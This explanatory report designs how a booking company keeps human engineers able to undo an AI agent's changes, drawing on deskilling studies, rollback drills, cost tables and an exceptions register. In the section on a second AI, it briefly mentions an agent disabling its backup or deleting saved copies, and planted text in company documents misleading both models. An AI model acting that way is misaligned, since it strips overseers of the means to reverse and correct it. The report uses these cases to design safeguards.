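### Rare, hard cases and no practice

Official guidance on AI in industrial plants warns that staff may lose their manual skills. Long before AI agents, Bainbridge (1983) described in *Ironies of Automation* how this happens in automated plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operators. The operators take over when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual. By then they may have spent years watching a machine do the work, and even experienced operators may have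 lost their skills.

Suppose the booking company's 12 engineers used to trace ten faults a month, and the agent now handles nine of them. Each engineer would then trace about one fault a year, and it would be one the agent could not solve.

Bainbridge also argued that people learn how a plant behaves by running it and seeing the results, and that they retain little from classroom teaching alone. The operators of her day had once controlled their plants by hand, but later generations would not have that experience. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Her paper is an argument based on earlier research and gives no rate at which skill fades.

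### What experts keep and what they lose

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, most of it in highly automated aircraft. The researchers turned off different parts of the automation and graded how well the pilots managed.

The pilots' hand-flying skills held up fairly well. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised without both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows which control inputs to make. But when the pilots flew an approach that way, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in only 3 of 48 cases, and never strayed more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude.

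The pilots did much worse on the thinking tasks. Without the computer that normally handles navigation, only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged where to abandon the landing by at least two nautical miles. Almost all the pilots could still tune the old radio equipment, but many lost track of where they were and what came next.

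Casner and colleagues also falsified some instruments and disabled the warnings that would have revealed the faults. Nearly every pilot noticed something was wrong. But only nine of the 16 worked out the problem when one heading indicator was false, and 12 followed a false altimeter away from their assigned altitude. Pilots who said they practised such failures in their regular training did no better. The researchers suggest that the training may cover only a few familiar failures.

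This is useful evidence about experts, because all the pilots said they had trained thoroughly in hand flying and basic navigation. It can't prove that they lost any skill, or show how fast, because nobody had given them the same test years earlier. The simulator was also harder than a real flight in one respect, because the copilot had been told not to offer advice.

Manual flying skills may fade faster than these results suggest. *Maintaining Manual Skills* (Werfelman, 2017) describes an earlier study in which 30 pilots flew five basic manoeuvres with little automation. About 75% said they practised these skills often, but the average grades were significantly below the standard for airline pilots. A company should therefore not accept an engineer's own estimate of how well she works without AI.

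Some of the newest evidence about experts comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they used AI only on some days. On the days without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 examinations (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

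The drop may have had other causes. The study compared different patients at different times, and Poland suspended its bowel screening programme partway through. The centres then took more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Budzyń and colleagues still found a drop after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but could not adjust for everything. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, less than before they had it. AI usually raises the rate in trials, so the patients or the workload may have changed as well.

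A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards, with no significant change. The confidence interval includes a fall to roughly 23%, so the trial could have missed a moderate loss.

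*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a three-year study at a single centre, reports that detection without AI did not decline there. The research team included developers of the AI system.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the doctors in their own study had stopped using it. Both results could be right if the effect wears off after doctors stop using AI. That would not help the booking company much, because its engineers need their skill in the first hour after losing the agent.

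Even the reassuring results come from people who kept doing the work. The Norwegian doctors examined patients throughout, and the AI only pointed things out to them. An engineer whose agent finds and fixes a fault may never look at the fault herself, so she could lose more skill than the doctors did.

### Learning a system that keeps changing

An engineer can also fall behind without forgetting anything, because the agent keeps replacing what she knew. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied how people learn something new with AI help. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python every week but had never used the Trio library. Everyone wrote two features with Trio, some with an AI assistant and some without, and then took a quiz.

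Anthropic, which published the research, reports that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The largest gap was on debugging questions, which ask why code fails. PPC Land reports that participants without AI ran into three times as many errors while working, so they may have had more practice at fixing them.

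How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it about concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But participants chose how to use it, and stronger programmers may have asked better questions. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke questions whether the experiment proves that AI makes people "slower and dumber", as some readers assume.

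The experiment can't show whether experts lose skills they already have, because nobody in it was an expert in Trio. It is still relevant to the booking company, because an engineer with 20 years' experience is a beginner with a service that the agent rewrote last week. If she asks the agent to explain the new service and checks the explanation against the code, she will probably be better prepared than if she only approves the change.

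Other research suggests the same but has similar limits. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, although they may have been struggling already. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site. Signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among most of them, but not among those linked to elite contests. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

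### When a pass expires

The company should set three limits on each passed test and repeat the test when it reaches any of them.

| Limit | Retest when | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 90 days have passed | People forget how to diagnose faults |
| Staff | An engineer joins, or the one who found the cause last time leaves | The test covered different people |
| System | The agent has changed a quarter of the code in the services the rollback affects | The engineers' knowledge is out of date |

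The 90 days come from the company's own rule, and no study has established the right interval for software engineers. The nearest evidence is a 1971 experiment, described by Casner and colleagues, in which researchers trained pilots and then stopped them flying for four months. The pilots retained their hand control well but became significantly worse at recalling procedures and recognising abnormal situations. US rules allow a pilot almost two years without flying before a solo flight in good visibility, but only six months before flying on instruments, which demands more thought. Ninety days is shorter than the four months after which those pilots had lost skill, so it is a reasonable place to start.

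The 90-day practice interval is still a guess. The FAA advises airlines not to set quotas for manual flying hours without scientific evidence, according to Werfelman. The company can collect its own evidence by recording which engineers fail and how long they had gone without practice. If three of the 12 engineers fail at 90 days, it should try 45. If all 12 pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, so one good round would not justify extending the interval to six months.

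The company should hold a test even when only one engineer is new, because with three engineers on duty from a rota of 12, she would work a quarter of all shifts. She should take the test with two colleagues before the company counts her as one of the three.

The limit on system change will often come before the 90-day limit. Suppose the engineers pass a test on payments on 1 March, so the 90 days end on 30 May. If the agent has changed a quarter of the payment code by 8 April, the retest is due that day, and the agent has to stop making payment changes until the engineers pass. A fixed script can count the changed lines. It should also trigger a retest if the agent adds a new dependency to any step of the rollback, even if that takes only a few lines.

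### Practising diagnosis

Engineers should spend most of their practice time finding the causes of faults. They can read the commands from a plan, and a fixed script can run many of them. The company can run that script on a copy of the system every night without using staff time. But nobody can write down the cause of a fault before it happens. In the failed permissions test, diagnosis took about five times as long as running the script.

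Diagnosis is also the skill the evidence gives most reason to worry about. The pilots could still control the aircraft but struggled to interpret false instrument readings, and the engineers who learned Trio with AI fell furthest behind on debugging.

Someone who takes over suddenly also doesn't know what the system has been doing recently. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. An engineer who has left everything to the agent has to learn this while customers wait.

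The company could give each engineer a one-hour drill every two weeks. She works alone on a copy of the system, without AI, and starts from an alert or a complaint. She has 45 minutes to identify the change that caused the problem and show her evidence, but she does not have to undo it. The tester then spends 15 minutes going through the cause with her, because people learn little from a drill if they never find out whether they were right.

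The faults need to vary, because an engineer who sees the same broken tax rate every month will learn to check the tax rate. In some drills, one of the monitoring displays should be wrong, so that she has to compare it with another source, as the pilots often failed to do. In others, the cause should be a hotel chain's failed connection rather than the agent, so that she doesn't learn to blame the latest change. Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies because trainers can't simulate faults that nobody has thought of.

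Engineers can also practise on real work. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. At the booking company, each engineer could spend an hour a week tracing ordinary complaints without AI, with the agent ready to help if one becomes urgent.

### The cost in staff hours

Suppose the agent makes ten types of change, and each full test lasts about six hours. Three colleagues have to cover the live services (18 hours), one person observes (6 hours), and another prepares the test and checks the result (4 hours), for a total of 28 person-hours. The company might also need five extra tests in a quarter because of new staff or changes to the system.

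| Activity in one quarter | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis drills | 12 engineers × 6 drills × 1 hour | 72 |
| Preparing faults for the drills | 12 faults × 2 hours | 24 |
| Tracing ordinary complaints without AI | 12 engineers × 13 weeks × 1 hour | 156 |
| Scheduled full tests | 10 tests × 28 hours | 280 |
| Extra full tests | 5 tests × 28 hours | 140 |
| **Total** | | **672** |

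Twelve engineers working 40 hours a week have 6,240 hours in a quarter, so this would take about 11% of their time. They would lose somewhat less working time than that, because they still resolve customers' complaints during the 156 hours, though more slowly than the agent would.

The drills take far less staff time than any other way to practise diagnosis. Each takes 80 minutes of staff time, including preparation, so the company can run 21 of them with the staff hours that one full test requires. But only a full test shows whether three people can complete the whole rollback in time.

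If the company could spare only half the total, or 336 hours, it could keep all the drills and the unaided work and still run three full tests a quarter. Under the company's own rule, the agent could then make at most three types of change.

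## What to do when people cannot undo a change

A company does not have to abandon a change that fails the rule. Permission software usually either allows an action or denies it, but *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes further responses, such as narrowing an agent's authority, modifying the action or deferring it. A company has similar choices when its engineers can't undo a change.

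| Choice | Works best when | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse it | The benefit is small | The company goes without the change |
| Split it into smaller changes | Undoing takes longer as the change gets bigger | Slower, and the parts add up |
| Delay the permanent part | Most of the change works without that part | Storage, and old data kept for longer |
| Limit it to a small share of the system | Faults are common and appear quickly | A small trial can miss rare faults |
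| Keep the old system running beside the new one | Both can receive the same data | Two systems to run and compare |
| Accept it as irreversible under a named person's authority | The effect has to be permanent | Nobody can reverse a mistake |

### Merging 12,000 pairs of customer records

Some of the booking company's customers have two records because they signed up with two email addresses. The agent plans to back up 12,000 such pairs, merge each pair into one record, and delete the originals. If it merges the records of a father and son who share a name, each can see the other's trips.

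Customers make about 240 new bookings a day under the merged records. If the company finds after a week that the matching was unreliable, engineers must decide which original record each of 1,680 bookings belongs to. At three minutes per booking, three engineers would need 28 hours, which exceeds the eight-hour limit.

Refusing the merge would be reasonable if the duplicates cause only five short phone calls a day. Splitting the merge into batches would also work. After the usual margin and fixed steps, the engineers have 175 minutes to undo a batch. A script needs 25 minutes to restore the records, which leaves 150 minutes for the engineers to reattach 150 bookings. A batch of 1,000 pairs collects about 140 bookings in a week, so the agent could merge 1,000 pairs a week and finish in 12 weeks. But someone has to check each batch before the next one starts, or the engineers may have to undo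 all 12.

A trial on 1% of the pairs would be less useful. If 1 merge in 200 is wrong, the chance that 120 merges include no wrong ones is 0.995¹²⁰, or 55%. With 600 merges it falls to 5%.

The company could also keep the old customer service running and write every booking to both versions. Engineers could then switch back in minutes, but they would lose any booking that had reached only the new version.

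Delaying the deletion is the best choice here. The agent hides the original records instead of deleting them and stores the email address the customer used for each new booking. A fixed script can then separate the records and reattach most of the bookings. IT Brew describes a similar arrangement at a cleaning-service company, where an agent holds new records in a temporary buffer so an employee can undo a mistaken overwrite.

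The company would delete the hidden records after 90 days. Nobody can undo the deletion, so the head of operations has to approve it by name. The company would have to delete a customer's records sooner if that customer has a legal right to erasure.

### When a strict rule does harm

Suppose attackers are exploiting a flaw in the login service and the agent has a fix ready. Nobody has rehearsed undoing this type of change, so the rule blocks the fix until the head of operations grants an exception. If she is asleep, the fix has to wait and the rule has made the company less safe.

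Rolling back the fix later could also be dangerous. If the fix stops some customers from logging in, reinstalling the old version would help them but reopen the security hole. The engineers would do better to keep the fix and correct it, or switch off the part that fails. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats recovery as choosing both which safe state to reach and how to reach it. The company could apply this in its rule by allowing a security fix if engineers can close the login page unaided and take bookings by telephone. One rehearsal of closing the page would cover many fixes.

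People can also be too slow to limit the damage. Wrong prices may cost the company a lot of money before engineers find the cause. The engineers can make things worse by mistyping old values or erasing a colleague's work with the wrong undo command. Prewritten scripts prevent some of these errors but don't help if the engineers have misdiagnosed the problem.

The rule also costs money when nothing goes wrong. If it blocks 12 of the agent's 120 daily changes, and each would have been worth $500, the company forgoes about $2.2 million a year. The rule is worth having only if the harm it prevents each year exceeds that amount plus the cost of tests and drills. A company whose worst credible fault would cost $50,000 could reasonably decide against the rule, or apply it only to payments and permissions.

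### How AI and people compare at recovery

Operators report that AI handles familiar problems much faster than people do. In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, Malik (2026) writes that agents on Microsoft's Azure network resolve over 90% of well-understood incidents without people, in minutes instead of hours. He works for Microsoft and gives few raw numbers. At Adobe, on-call engineers took an average of 18.4 minutes to triage an alert and an agent took 2.3, according to *Agentic Observability* (2026). Triage is only the start of a recovery, but diagnosis has been the slowest part for the booking company.

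The survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes a trial with on-call engineers of an assistant called Nissist. Compared with manual work, Nissist cut the time to mitigate an incident by about 99% for simple incidents and 95% for hard ones. It handled 53% of the hard ones by itself.

Agents do worse in tests built to resemble messy live systems. In *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents fixed between 40.4% and 78.5% of 90 problems, depending on the agent and model. In *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), the best configuration passed 64.3% of trials on 20 tasks.

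*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) ran a continuous test, injecting about 60 overlapping faults in an hour and removing each after 4 to 12 minutes if it was still unrepaired. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time. The best AI method scored 41.3 out of 100, and a fixed runbook without AI came second with 33.5. The runbook and several AI methods left customers with worse service than doing nothing would have. In one run, Claude Code identified the faulty service but tried two configuration changes and a patch before rolling back, which was too late for the repair to count.

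Tian and colleagues deliberately made the load extreme. They also kept each run under $8, so stronger models might do better. The test did not include people, who might have repaired even fewer faults in 12 minutes.

None of these results compares AI and people at undoing the same AI-made change. The booking company could make this comparison itself by also giving each rehearsal's fault to an agent, working on a second copy of the system.

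### Rollback by a second AI

The main alternative to human rollback is a second AI that undoes the first one's changes. It would be fast and would not get tired. But it has to be independent of the first AI in several ways, and each way of separating them still leaves them with something in common.

| What differs | What this protects against | What the two may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A flaw in one model | Mistakes learned from similar training data |
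| Supplier | One company's outage or withdrawal | A cloud host or network connection |
| Credentials | An agent that disables its backup or deletes the saved copies | The system that issues credentials |
| Instructions | A wrong instruction to the agent | Company documents and change records |

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. People's errors may be less alike than models' errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human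 forecasters.

The same thing happens with code. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment that had found shared faults in programs written by different people, and reported the results in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They ran 48 programs, written by agents using models from several suppliers, on a million test inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake.

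Redundancy still helped. When three programs voted on each answer, average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million. But one very poor program accounted for more than half of the individual failures, so much of the gain probably came from outvoting it.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested which differences between programs best keep them from failing together. Voting among three programs from different models achieved 44% of the improvement that fully independent failures would have given, compared with 27% for three programs from one model. Rewording the request made little difference. Failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, which is discouraging for a backup meant for unusual situations.

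These studies tested answers and short programs, not rollbacks, but they suggest testing a second AI on faults that the first agent actually caused. Suppose the second AI fails on 5% of ordinary faults but on 40% of the first agent's, because both misread the same document. A test on ordinary faults would make the second AI look far more dependable than it is.

The second AI should also restore saved copies rather than devise its own way to undo a change. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) reports that restoring an agent's saved instructions brought back its original behaviour, but having an AI write new instructions to undo a change did not. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents corrected only 66 of their 201 errors on web tasks without help. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) concludes that agents operating computers lack both the tendency and the ability to return to an earlier state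 on their own.

A second supplier is very good protection against an outage of one model. If each supplier is unavailable 0.5% of the time, a company using one loses its AI for about 44 hours a year. With two suppliers that fail independently, it would lose both for 13 minutes a year. A shared cause, such as a network fault that cuts off both for 0.05% of the time, raises this to nearly five hours, which is still a large improvement.

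A second AI helps much less when people distrust AI in general. If an intruder has planted misleading text in the company's documents, both models may follow it. If staff have cut the outside connections to contain the intruder, they can't reach either supplier. And if they don't yet know why the agent misbehaved, they have no good reason to assume another model is safe. Buyers should ask how independent a product's checks are, since Shi and DiFranzo found a clear account of this in only 4 of their 63 documents.

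### Automatic rollback first, with people behind it

The company can use an automatic rollback for speed and keep a human one for when the automatic one fails. Suppose a pricing fault costs $2,000 a minute. A fixed script, which works 95% of the time, undoes it in 3 minutes. People need 50 minutes with a rehearsed plan, and a day if they have to improvise.

| Arrangement | Average loss per fault |
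|---|---|
| People only, with a rehearsed plan | $100,000 |
| Script first, then improvised repair | $150,000 |
| Script first, then people with a rehearsed plan | $11,000 |

The company would use the human plan only once in 20 faults, but without it the average loss would be almost 14 times as high. The script and the human plan need separate copies of the old prices. If half of the script's failures came from a damaged copy that the engineers also relied on, the engineers would have to improvise in those cases, and the average loss would rise to about $83,000.

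The automatic part should normally be a fixed script, tested the way engineers test an aircraft's backup computers or a grid's restart controller. In *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026), a fixed runbook resolved about 76% of incidents and an AI without a safety check resolved 72%. If the company uses AI here, it should limit the AI to a list of permitted actions and try each repair on an isolated copy first. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) found in 500 trials that these two measures together raised the share of successful rollbacks from 55% to 90%. An unrestricted AI damaged 25.6% of the services that had been working. Restricting its actions cut this to 14.2%, and also trying repairs on an isolated copy first cut it to 5.2%.

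The script should start when a measurement reaches a set threshold, try once, and then call the engineers with a list of the steps it completed. If it kept retrying, it might overwrite their work. A written plan saves the engineers time. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) cites Google's estimate that a good playbook makes repairs about three times as fast.

People are needed only after an automatic rollback has failed, so having one does not justify giving them more time. The company can allow more time if engineers can limit the damage quickly. If they can stop selling the affected rooms within five minutes, and lost sales then cost $200 a minute, another four hours of work brings the total loss to $58,000. That is less than the company would lose by selling rooms at the wrong prices for 50 minutes.

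This arrangement lets the agent make changes that people could not undo fast enough by themselves. It also gives engineers less practice, so the company can't cut the drills. Waghmare and Sufi say that an undo command is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone. The company would need to verify both ways of undoing a change before relying on them.

### A register of exceptions with a limit

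Some changes will fail even the tiered rule, and each exception may look reasonable by itself. If each irreversible change independently has a 2% chance of going badly wrong, the chance that at least one does is 18% for ten changes and 64% for 50 (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant approval requests lead to habit, fatigue and superficial consent. They recommend saving people's attention for consequential changes that are hard to reverse. More human review does not always improve results. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* found that a fixed policy that sent 43.8% of decisions to people resolved fewer incidents than a method that chose which cases to send.

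The booking company could therefore keep a register of open exceptions, each with an owner, and limit their combined worst credible loss to $150,000.

| Exception | Worst credible loss | If it goes wrong | Closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel 30 hotel reservations | $9,000 | Pay for other rooms | After the last stay |
| Email new terms to 200,000 customers | $60,000 | Send a correction and honour the better terms | After 60 days |
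| Delete the original customer records | $5,000 | Ask affected customers for their details | After 30 days |

These come to $74,000. Suppose the agent proposes to move to a new payment provider and close the old account, with a worst credible loss of $120,000. That would bring the total to $194,000, so the company has to wait until the exception for the new terms closes. It could also keep the old account open for three months so that engineers could switch back, which might remove the need for an exception.

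All three exceptions in the table depend on the same customer data, so one fault in it could affect them all. This is a reason to add up their worst losses, even if they are unlikely to happen together.

The limit should also cover the number of exceptions, perhaps ten open at once and two new ones a week, so that the head of operations has time to consider each. She should not be able to raise either limit herself, because she is the person under pressure to approve the next change. In an emergency she could exceed them for a security fix, but the agent would then make no other irreversible changes until the register was back within its limits.
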